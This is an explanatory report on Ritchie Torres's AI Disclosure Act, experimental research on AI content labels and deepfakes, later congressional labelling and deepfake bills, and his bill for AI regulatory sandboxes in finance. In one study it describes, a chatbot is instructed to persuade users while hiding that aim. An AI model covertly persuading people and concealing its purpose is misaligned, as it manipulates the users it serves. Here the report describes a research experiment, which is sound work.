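# Ritchie Torres on AI regulation, misinformation and deepfakes

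## Torres's June 2023 statement and the AI Disclosure Act

Ritchie Torres is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from New York's 15th congressional district, in the Bronx. He was born in 1988, grew up in public housing in the borough and won a seat on the New York City Council at 25. According to his congressional office, that made him the city's youngest elected official and the first openly LGBTQ person elected in the Bronx. He entered Congress on 3 January 2021 and sits on the House Committee on Financial Services, which mostly handles banks, securities markets and housing.

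In June 2023 Torres introduced the AI Disclosure Act, a bill to require labels on everything generative AI produces. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. People can use such tools to make deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. Some deepfakes are jokes, while others are disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that also covers honest mistakes. AI fakes of both sorts were in the news that spring, and Fox News recalled two of them. One was an image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral in May and appeared to cause a brief dip in the stock market. The other was a video Donald Trump had shared to mock the launch of Ron DeSantis's presidential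 campaign, which showed Adolf Hitler and Dick Cheney among the guests.

Torres wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce the labels. The FTC enforces US consumer protection law against most businesses, mainly through the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A typical violation is a company lying about what its product does.

### The statement

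Axios' *Scoop* reported the bill on 3 June 2023, two days before Torres introduced it, and quoted a few lines from his statement. Other outlets quoted more over the following days. The longest extract is in *Rep. Ritchie Torres introduces AI legislation*, from The Riverdale Press, a local newspaper. The full statement is little more than a hundred words long but covers a good deal.

Torres began by calling AI "the most revolutionary technology of our time". He gave no argument for this and, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, probably felt no need to. The claim is about AI in general, but his bill covers only generative AI. The bill would not cover a system that scores loan applications or picks targets for a drone, though such a system could be just as revolutionary.

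Most of the reports quoted Torres's next line, that AI "has the potential to be a weapon of mass disinformation, dislocation, and destruction". The phrase plays on "weapons of mass destruction" and groups harms that have little in common. Disinformation has a settled meaning. Dislocation presumably means job losses, but Torres did not explain it. Destruction could mean almost anything, from a cyberattack on a power station to human extinction. The word "weapon" narrows the meaning slightly, since a weapon needs someone to wield it. Torres seems to have had in mind people misusing AI more than AI systems acting against people's wishes.

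Torres also wanted Congress to craft a regulatory framework for the "existential risks of AI", a phrase that in debates about AI usually refers to threats to humanity's survival. The Hill's *Torres to introduce bill requiring disclosure of AI content* noted that AI experts and industry leaders had signed an open letter that same week ranking the risks from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Torres may have been echoing the letter, or he may have used "existential" loosely to mean "very serious", as politicians often do. He named no particular threat to humanity's survival, and he expected the work to occupy Congress for "years and decades to come", which seems slow for a threat of that kind.

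Torres then warned of danger "in both under-regulating and over-regulating". He gave no example of either, so almost any AI bill could fit between the two. The warning does show that he worried about stifling AI from the start, before he co-led a 2024 bill to let financial firms test AI under relaxed rules.

Torres ended by proposing disclosure, which means telling audiences that AI made the content. He called it "the simplest place to start" and wanted it for all generative AI output, whether text, images, video or audio. He conceded that disclosure was "by no means a magic bullet" but called it a "common-sense starting point" on a long road to regulation.

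Torres's acknowledgment that disclosure has limits matters because it would address so little of the harm he described. At best, a label helps with disinformation. It does nothing for a translator whose clients have switched to software, and nothing to prevent destruction in any sense of the word. Torres did not say what should come after disclosure.

Torres very likely had deepfakes or elections in mind, but he mentioned neither in the passages that reporters quoted. The closest he came was the word "disinformation". Reporters made the connection themselves. Nextgov's *New bill proposes warning labels to AI-generated material* ran under a photograph of a woman watching a manipulated video of Trump and Barack Obama, and mentioned an advertisement that the Republican National Committee had made with generative AI. Axios compared the bill with an earlier one on AI in political advertising by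 Yvette Clarke, another New York Democrat.

### What the bill requires

The bill, H.R. 3831, consists of a short title, one operative sentence and an enforcement clause. In the operative sentence of U.S. Congress' *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023), "generative artificial intelligence shall include on any output" the words "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence."

The sentence is odd because it places the duty on the software, whereas laws normally place duties on people or organisations (a manufacturer shall print a warning). Software cannot pay a fine, so the enforcement clause applies to "any person who violates" the requirement, but it doesn't indicate who that person would be. It could be the company that trained the model, another company that built an app on it, or the user who typed the request and published the result. Holistic AI, a firm that sells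 compliance services, took the violators to be "those using generative AI without this disclaimer" in its commentary *AI Disclosure Act of 2023*. The bill's wording fits the tool's developer or operator better, since they decide what the tool attaches to its output, but a court could go either way. Lawmakers can avoid the problem easily enough. A later House bill, as the Associated Press reporter David Klepper described it in *New bipartisan bill would require online identification, labeling of AI-generated videos*, would require AI developers to mark their products' output in metadata and online platforms to show users a label.

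Torres's bill also does not define "generative artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence" or "output". Chatbots are perhaps a clear case, but phones that suggest the next word of a message, translation programs, and photo editors that fill in the background behind a deleted person also generate text or images. Axios listed the line between generative AI and other AI among the questions that federal agencies would have to settle.

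The bill contains no exemptions. Its phrase "any output" covers satire, film effects, private notes and computer code, and an English disclaimer inserted into a data file may prevent other programs from reading it. The bill sets no rules for the disclaimer's size or placement, its translation into other languages, or how to add written words to a sound recording. It has no effective date, so the requirement would have applied from the day the bill became law.

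The law firm Mintz's newsletter *New AI Disclosure Bill and AI Strategic Plan Update* (2023) noted how much the three-page bill left open and concluded that the imprecision appeared to be "by design". It cited a Torres spokesperson, who had told The Hill that the office hoped the bill's "nuts and bolts" would become the starting point for part of a larger package, and that it would defer to the FTC on how best to enforce the bill. That is a reasonable way to draft a placeholder, but the enforcement clause refers three times to regulations issued under the disclaimer requirement, and no clause tells the FTC to write any, sets a deadline or expressly gives it the power to do so. The agency would have had to settle the questions the bill left open while facing a dispute over its authority to do so.

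The AI Disclosure Act would treat a missing disclaimer as a violation of a rule under section 18(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the FTC define specific practices as unfair or deceptive in advance. The FTC would not need to prove in each case that leaving off the label had deceived anybody, because Congress would already have decided that point. The FTC could also seek civil penalties sooner. When a company breaks only the Act's general ban on deception, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against it first and can seek civil penalties if the company then disobeys. When a company breaks a rule, the FTC can ask a court for penalties the first time, provided the company knew, or plainly should have known, that the rule forbade what it did. The maximum penalty in 2023 was about $50,000 per violation. A chatbot may give millions of answers a day, so the theoretical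 total is enormous, though courts must weigh a company's culpability and its ability to pay.

The bill would also have given the FTC only the "same jurisdiction" it has under the existing FTC Act. That Act excludes most non-profits, and it leaves banks to the banking regulators, although Holistic AI assumed that the FTC's jurisdiction covered them. A bank's customer-service chatbot, the one kind of generative AI clearly within the remit of Torres's own committee, might therefore have fallen entirely outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

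### Four cases

Working through some examples shows where the bill would have had a grip.

The bill's disclaimer requirement is easiest to apply to a chatbot's answer, such as a cake recipe. The answer is an output, generative AI produced it, and a company subject to the FTC runs the service. The company can easily comply by adding a line of text under the answer. The bill's wording, "any output", suggests that every answer needs this line, though Axios listed the disclaimer's frequency among the open questions. But the person who asked the chatbot already knows where the answer came from. The label would help someone who later finds the recipe on a website. However, the first user may have copied the text without the label, and the bill doesn't ban removing it.

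The second case is an email that AI drafts and a person then edits. When the draft leaves the tool it must carry the disclaimer. Suppose the sender rewrites half of it, deletes the disclaimer along with two weak paragraphs, and presses send. On a narrow reading nobody has broken the law, because the software labelled its output and the finished email is the sender's own. On a broad reading the label exists for the sake of the recipient and has to survive the editing, but then someone must decide how much rewriting turns an AI email into a human one. Mintz singled out mixed content of this kind as a question the bill does not address. The fixed wording makes matters worse, since it has no room for "in part". An email that is nine-tenths human would go out under a notice that AI generated it, which is itself a little misleading. (The FTC would have no business with a private note to a friend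 in any case. A company's marketing emails are another matter.)

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone to produce new speech in the same voice. A campaign could use it in an advertisement to make an opponent appear to admit planning a tax rise. The audio is an output, and Torres's statement expressly included audio. If the company behind the software failed to attach the disclaimer, the FTC could act against the company. But the company might comply, perhaps with a spoken notice at the end of the clip, and the campaign might then cut the notice off. Even if the bill bound users, a candidate's committee is not a business selling things to consumers, and the FTC has traditionally left political advertising to other bodies such as the Federal Election Commission. Torres's bill covers a wider range of material than Clarke's, and Axios called it "even broader", but Clarke's bill would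 probably have been stronger against a campaign that wants to deceive voters.

Another difficulty with the political case is that the disclaimer covers how a recording was made, not whether its content is true. A candidate who cloned her own voice to deliver her own speech in Spanish would need the same nine-word disclaimer as a rival who used AI to fake a confession from her. Listeners would have to work out the difference themselves. Researchers have since run experiments on how people respond to such labels.

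The last case is a fake video made abroad. The bill has no clause on foreign conduct, but it has the same reach as the Federal Trade Commission Act, which since 2006 has covered foreign business practices that cause foreseeable injury in the United States. At least on paper, the bill would therefore apply to a foreign company that sells an unlabelled video generator to Americans. In practice, it would not reach a propaganda unit or a lone troublemaker. They could run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, switch off whatever adds the label, and post the video under a false name, leaving the FTC with nobody to fine. An American platform that showed the video would have no duty under the bill.

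Across these cases, the bill works best on the companies least inclined to deceive anyone. A large AI developer with lawyers and a reputation would add the disclosure, but someone producing disinformation intends to deceive and would remove it. The bill was therefore worst placed to stop disinformation, the danger Torres put first in his statement. Labels could still help, because people also spread plenty of false material in good faith, and a label that stayed attached might make them hesitate.

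### Mace's objection

The best-known Republican reaction came from Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who then chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. Fox News Digital reported her view as being that the bill was not the "best solution", but she had said, more mildly, that "this particular bill may not be the best solution". She immediately added that a disclaimer would "empower users to make informed decisions" about what they read and watch, and that people deserve to know when content comes from AI, "especially in politics". Mintz seems right to count this as qualified bipartisan support for the idea of a disclaimer, if not for the bill itself.

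Mace did not say what a better solution would be, so it is hard to know how much she and Torres disagreed. If she meant that a label alone is not enough, Torres had already agreed, describing it as "by no means a magic bullet" and a "starting point". An aide had also told Axios that the bill's contents were meant to become part of a larger legislative package. If she meant that this label was badly designed, too broad in what it covers and too vague about who must comply, Torres's statement does not answer her. His own warning about over-regulating might even support her objection, since the bill requires a notice on every output of every generative system. The bill is also weakest on politics, the area she cared about most, because of the FTC's limits.

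### What became of the bill

Torres introduced H.R. 3831 on 5 June 2023, and the House referred it that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, on which he did not sit. The bill went to the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce on 9 June, the last action listed in LegiScan's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023). Its only co-sponsor was Daniel Goldman, another New York Democrat. No Republicans, including Mace, co-sponsored it.

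When Torres announced his bill, some senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, were in the early stages of work on broad AI legislation, and Torres's strategy depended on such legislation passing. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat with a strong interest in AI, told Axios at the time that he thought a series of smaller bills was more likely to pass. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the next year and a half, and Torres's bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

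Torres does not appear to have reintroduced the AI Disclosure Act. The consumer-protection section of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August 2026, includes several AI disclosure bills but none from Torres, although the law firm selects which bills to include. None of his press release titles from May to October 2026, collected in Capitol Releases' *Ritchie Torres*, refers to a new labelling bill.

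Other members of Congress have proposed different approaches to AI labeling. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, proposed a voluntary pilot in June 2026 and spoke against "one-size-fits-all labels", according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026). A week later, Josh Gottheimer and two colleagues announced a bipartisan bill that would put the label in a file's metadata and have the FTC write the technical rules, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026).

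## Deepfakes and elections: what labels can do and what Torres has backed

Torres called disclosure "the simplest place to start", but its value depends on how labels affect the people who see them. A label might tell people where something came from, make them doubt a false claim, or make them less persuaded by an argument. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a voter can know that AI wrote a leaflet and still find it convincing.

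### What labels do to an audience

Labels are good at showing people where a message came from, at least when people have no other clue. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a public policy. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw an AI label, nearly 95% believed the label.

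Torres's bill is easiest to apply to chatbot answers, but a label adds least there because people already know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot and then asked what they had been talking to. At least 98% said an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

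Getting people to doubt false content is harder. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments on 7,579 Americans, using real social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small shift. A label calling the image "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The plain AI label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share the post. This suggests that the label may not make people hesitate before sharing a fake in good faith, although what people say they would share is only a rough guide to what they do share.

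Every post in those experiments was false, so a reader who distrusted anything with a label would have appeared to judge the posts well. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* by mixing true and false claims. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 mock posts, 12 with AI images and 12 with human-made ones. In each set, six claims were true and six were false. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places.

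Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, false claims accompanied by AI images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They seem to have taken an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true.

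This matters for elections because much visual misinformation pairs a real photograph with a false caption. AI labels don't directly address this kind of misinformation and may make it more believable.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues think unlabelled AI fakes gain credibility in the same way, but their evidence is weaker here. Their third group, for whom a third of the AI images had no label, did worse on false claims with AI images than the group that saw every label. That could be because some of the helpful labels were missing. It does not show that the unlabelled fakes were more believable than they would have been on a site with no labels. An earlier study of news headlines, by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, found no spillover onto unlabelled content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, nevertheless lists greater belief in unlabelled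 misleading AI content among the side effects that researchers have reported. The risk is plausible but probably not yet established.

Labels can also make people trust ordinary content less. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a notice designed to comply with several laws and proposals, including Torres's bill. They showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale but did not change support for the policy. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may fade as people become familiar with the technology. If it does, labels may also do less to make people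 doubt false content.

### Persuasion

Disinformation in an election campaign is meant to change minds, and the results on whether labels prevent that are the worst for Torres's approach. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that each argued for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. That shift differed by 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points either way.

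This result may not apply broadly. The label "expert AI model" sounds almost like a recommendation, unlike Torres's disclaimer. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages, so they tested honest advocacy rather than lies. They chose topics on which few people had firm views. Voters have much firmer views of presidential candidates, so a single message would probably move them less to begin with.

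Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a plainer label and found much the same result. Their chatbot argued for a policy over two to six turns, with secret instructions to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. People who saw no label shifted their views by 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent AI label shifted by 13.1. Another group, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, shifted by only 6.3 points.

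People discounted the chatbot's arguments only once they knew its purpose. The study doesn't show which part of the disclosure caused this, and the effect may wear off as people get used to such notices. Still, the result suggests that voters would gain more from knowing who sent a message and why than from knowing that AI wrote it. Rules on political advertising already take that approach when they require an advertisement to name its sponsor.

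Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that many people are still influenced by a deepfake after being told it is fake. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty based on the video, compared with 47.1% of those told beforehand that it was a deepfake. The third experiment used a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, and the share fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56% with one.

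The warning helped a lot, but about half the audience still relied on the fake video. Some of them had not believed the warning. Even among people who said they knew the video was fake, roughly half used it as evidence of guilt.

The groups were small, some with fewer than 40 people. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who is guilty within the story even though viewers know he is played by an actor. People might judge a real politician more carefully, or according to party loyalty. On the other hand, the warning was much blunter than Torres's disclaimer, which does not call anything fake.

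### Getting round a label, and who would not bother

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the label reached the audience. Someone who wants to deceive voters will try to prevent that by turning off the labelling or cutting out a visible notice. Hidden labels are not much harder to remove. Many companies use a standard called C2PA, which stores a file's origin and editing history in signed metadata, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that a screenshot does not keep this metadata. Some platforms also strip it from files that users upload.

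A deceiver can also label a real video as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a genuine video in which an actor, playing the official, confessed, and falsely warned them that it was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from about 90% to 66%. The existence of fakes lets guilty people, including politicians caught on tape, dismiss real evidence, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

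Defenders of a labelling law usually reply that it is still worth having because it binds everyone else. Advertising agencies, newsrooms and hobbyists mostly don't want to hide their use of AI, and many of them rely on tools from a few large companies, so a duty on those companies would cover all these users at once. It would also catch deceivers who use whatever tool is handy and leave the label on. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels in the Höltervennhoff experiment said they would like them on real platforms. Gallegos and colleagues add that a label can help people choose what to read even if it does not change how they react to the content.

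This is a good argument for transparency but a weaker one for labels as a defence against disinformation. If only honest producers label their work, people start to take unlabelled content as authentic, which helps dishonest producers. Honest producers may also be tempted to stop labelling, because labelled posts drew less engagement in studies cited by *Drowning in AI Slop*. A labelling law can limit both problems if labels are hard to remove and platforms have to display them, but Torres's bill provided for neither.

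### Bills that go further

About seven weeks after Torres introduced his bill, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a more careful one in the Senate. The *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would require a visible notice on images, a spoken one on audio, and provenance metadata, which is machine-readable data in a file recording which tool made it and when. The disclosure would have to be permanent or hard to remove, as far as technology allows. Content would count as AI-generated only if AI substantially created or changed it in a way that alters what a reasonable person would take from it, so a spell-checked email would not need a label.

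The bill would require developers to make users promise not to remove the label, and to cut off anyone they had reason to believe had removed it. This would be useful against customers of an online service, but a developer cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the model. Like Torres's bill, it would require the AI system itself to label its output, and it lapsed at the same time.

Schatz tried again in June 2026, with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. U.S. Congress' *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) would put the duty on the provider of the system. Platforms would have to show a visible label whenever a file's metadata marks it as AI-made, and they could not remove that metadata. The bill would also forbid adding false provenance information to deceive people and selling tools promoted for deceptively removing labels. Courts could award up to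 $25,000 per violation.

Sen. Warner called this an "anti-circumvention model" (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). But it has a gap for elections, because the ban on knowingly distributing AI content without its label covers only people who do so "for financial benefit". It seems not to cover a volunteer who crops the label off a fake confession and posts it without pay. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

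Two House bills from 2026 have the same name and nearly the same sponsors. One is H.R. 8479, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced in April with Don Beyer and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. Foushee said that clear labelling "must be required" (Rep. Foushee's office, *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI*, 2026). The bill would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio (S&P Global, 2026). It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, set up task forces on watermarks and labels. Congress Docket's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* lists no action since the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

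The other bill, H.R. 8893, is in effect the first one without the labelling requirement. The same three members introduced it in May, together with Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican. U.S. Congress' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) keeps the task forces, which would have 270 days to recommend standards, and places no duty on AI companies or platforms. The House sent this version to the Science Committee alone, so it could move without Energy and Commerce, which may well be why Foushee split it off. The committee approved it 35 to 0 on 25 June, according to House Science Committee Republicans, so dropping the requirement evidently made agreement much easier. The bill then went to the full House, the furthest any of these labelling bills is known to have got.

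H.R. 9578 would require a label in a file's metadata "or by other technological means". PolicySoup's *To require AI-generated content is labeled as AI-generated* shows that the bill reached the House on 2 July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, but does not name a sponsor. It is almost certainly the Spot the Fakes Act, which Josh Gottheimer announced on 1 July with Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, describes the bill as building on C2PA. The bill would therefore have the same screenshot problem, unless the Federal Trade Commission's technical rules dealt with it.

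All the 2026 bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed them by then.

### Banning the fake instead of labelling it

Some deepfake bills would use bans instead of labels. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, would ban distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Unlike Torres's disclaimer requirement, it would treat a faked confession differently from a candidate's honest use of her own cloned voice. But a ban on political speech invites a stronger First Amendment challenge than a label would, and an anonymous forger abroad is just as hard to find. In August 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as only introduced.

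Labels are even less use against sexual deepfakes, which humiliate the person shown even when viewers know they are fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of being notified. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate in January 2026. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness, including voice clones, had not moved beyond introduction by August.

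### Torres's record since June 2023

Torres was not among the members who launched the Foushee or Gottheimer bills.

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. Both opponents were Republicans, so Torres did not vote against it, but no record turned up of whether he voted for it or missed the vote.

No record turned up of Torres co-sponsoring the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the DEFIANCE Act or the NO FAKES Act. U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), a July bill to require disclaimers on political advertisements that use generative AI, has a "Mrs. Torres of California" among its sponsors, but she is Norma Torres, another House Democrat.

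A search for interviews, op-eds, letters and posts by Ritchie Torres about deepfakes or AI election misinformation after June 2023 found none.

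## AI in finance and Torres's later positions on regulation, 2024 to 2026

Torres's most sustained work on AI since the AI Disclosure Act has been in finance. On 5 August 2024 he and French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, which would have let banks, lenders and investment firms test AI products under relaxed rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. They introduced a revised version, H.R. 4801, in July 2025, after Hill had become chair of the Financial Services Committee. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, and Josh Gottheimer joined them, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, led the effort in the Senate.

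Regulators call this kind of arrangement a regulatory sandbox. A firm tests a product for a limited time under modified rules while the regulator supervises. In congressional testimony that praised the bill, Reisman (2025) noted that Britain, Singapore and US states such as North Carolina and Delaware have set up sandboxes for new technology.

In the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, Torres said of the 2025 version that Congress had a responsibility to ensure "responsible innovation that protects consumers". He said the labs would give regulators "a safe and structured way to engage with cutting-edge technologies" and that the bill "ensures that innovation and oversight go hand in hand". The statement doesn't mention the weapons and existential risks he cited in June 2023, though its tone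 fits his warning then about over-regulating. Support for innovation is easier to find in the bill than oversight.

### How a firm would get a waiver

The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), as Hill introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers seven federal agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the National Credit Union Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Each would set up an "AI Innovation Lab" or assign the lab's work to an existing office.

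A firm that one of these agencies regulates could apply to run an "AI test project", meaning a financial product or service, other than insurance, that makes "substantial use" of AI. The firm would name a regulation it wants the agency to waive or modify, propose another way to comply, and explain why the alternative is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks. It would also submit a business plan, an end date and proposed limits on the project's size and growth.

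For the application to succeed, the project must also do at least one of three things: serve the public interest, improve access to financial products, or promote consumer or investor protection. It must bring some business or compliance benefit, such as greater efficiency. It must not threaten the financial system or national security, and it must be consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

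If the firm shows that it "more likely than not" meets the requirements, the ordinary standard of proof in a civil lawsuit, the agency has to approve the project. This leaves the agency little room to refuse a project that meets the requirements but still looks unwise, though it can attach conditions. Until the project ends, the agency may enforce the named regulation only as the agreed plan sets out, and the other agencies may not enforce it unless the plan provides for that.

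### One application, from January to September

Suppose the bill were law and a nonbank online lender wanted to use an AI model to decide who gets a loan. Its regulator would be the CFPB, whose Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons. Because the model combines hundreds of factors, the lender would prefer to tell applicants what change would have got them the loan, such as $200 less in monthly debt payments. On 4 January, it files an application asking the CFPB to modify the rule.

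The CFPB has 120 days to decide, until 4 May. It can extend the deadline once by another 120 days, to 1 September. If it has not decided by then, the bill treats the application as approved. The test then runs for at least a year, so it could not end before 1 September of the following year. The bill sets no maximum length for tests and would require agencies to write procedures for extending them.

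In an ordinary approval, the agency sends the firm a notice setting out the terms, the end date and any conditions. There is no such notice if approval is automatic because the agency ran out of time, so presumably the lender's own proposal takes effect as written. The text does not cover what happens if the agency misses the first deadline without extending it, because automatic approval comes only at the end of the extension.

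If the CFPB refuses on 4 May, it must give written reasons, and it cannot take enforcement action against the lender over the proposed project until 3 June, 30 days later. A lender that had already started using the model would have that month to stop. It could also amend its application and resubmit it, but it could resubmit no more than two applications "substantially similar" to the one refused, a phrase the bill does not define.

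Even after an approval, agencies could still act against the lender for fraud or for "unsafe or unsound" practices, the banking regulators' term for conduct that puts an institution at risk. The exception for unsafe or unsound practices covers only the part of the bill on approvals, so it seems not to apply during the 30 days after a refusal, possibly because of a drafting error.

An agency could also ask a federal court to halt a project that poses an "immediate danger" to consumers or investors, a risk to markets, deposit insurance funds or national security, or a risk of money-laundering violations. This power appears under the heading "Denial", but it refers to any "AI test project", so it probably covers approved ones too.

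Each agency would report to Congress within two years of the bill becoming law, and then annually for seven more years. The reports would give overall findings and lessons without naming the firms.

### Regulations, not statutes

The waiver provision in the bill as introduced refers only to "a regulation issued by the appropriate financial regulatory agency", and a separate provision extends this to regulations that other financial agencies issue or enforce. According to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), an applicant would identify the "regulations or statutes" it wants waived or modified, but the bill's text does not support the inclusion of statutes. The bill mentions statutes when defining which products qualify as test projects, which may be the source of the law firm's reading.

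The difference would matter to the online lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning someone down. Even if the CFPB relaxed Regulation B, the lender would still have to obey the Act, which its new notices might well violate. The bill also restricts only the seven agencies, and nothing in it would stop a rejected borrower from suing under the Act or a state attorney general from enforcing state law.

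Consumer groups therefore overstate the bill's reach when they say it would let firms escape whole statutes. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026), for instance, warned of waivers of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. But the concern has some basis, because Congress often writes a broad duty and leaves the details to regulators.

Lending discrimination is probably the most important example. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender can be liable if its practices put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The advocacy organisation Consumer Reports (2025) argued that this doctrine is essential for AI, because intent is hard to prove when nobody can see how a model reached its decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact by name, and the doctrine has rested largely on Regulation B and court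 rulings. A waiver of Regulation B could therefore remove much of the protection without changing the statute.

### The case for the sandbox

Supporters argue that rules written before modern AI can block useful products, and that a supervised test lets regulators learn before they write new ones. Rounds also raised competition, citing a 2023 SEC proposal on predictive data analytics that he said would have raised compliance costs and "locked out smaller players" (Mintz, 2025). Large banks can pay lawyers to work out how an old rule applies to a new model, while a start-up may give up. The American Fintech Council (2025), which represents financial technology companies and banks, also backs the bill.

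Rounds's example is weaker than it looks, because the SEC never adopted that rule. It shows what a future regulator might do, but is little evidence of whether existing rules are holding anything back. The sponsors' announcement names no useful AI product that a current regulation has blocked, and in it Rounds said that the industry "has been using AI for decades". *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), a brief for the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, uses the same fact against the bill, arguing that firms don't need waivers because they already use AI in customer service, lending and trading while following the law. Supporters could fairly answer that there is no record of products that nobody dared to build, but a few concrete cases would strengthen their argument considerably.

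The argument about learning is better, and closest to Torres's own. An agency that studies an application and watches the product in use should understand AI better than one that first hears of it through complaints. But the bill as introduced does not expressly require firms to send results to their regulator, so the agency would have to require this in its rules or as a condition of approval. By May 2026, a press release from the debt collectors' trade group ACA International, carried by Mass Insider (2026), described such a duty as a key provision of the bill, so the text may have changed.

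### The case against it

The National Association of Consumer Advocates wrote to the committee that a firm would have to show that its project poses no risk to the financial system or national security, but not that it poses no major risk to consumers. The text supports this, since consumer protection is only one of three ways to pass the first test. A lender could pass by improving access to credit, even if some of the new loans were bad for the people who took them. The agency could refuse if the firm's plan for managing risks was poor, and it could impose conditions, but nothing requires it to put consumers first.

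Critics also object that a project would be hard to stop once it was running. An agency that found an approved chatbot misquoting interest rates could not simply withdraw the waiver. It would have to persuade a judge that customers were in immediate danger, unless the agreed plan allowed it to step in or the errors amounted to fraud or an unsafe practice. Woodall notes that the phrase "immediate danger to consumers or investors" appears in no other federal financial law, so the first cases would partly be about what it means.

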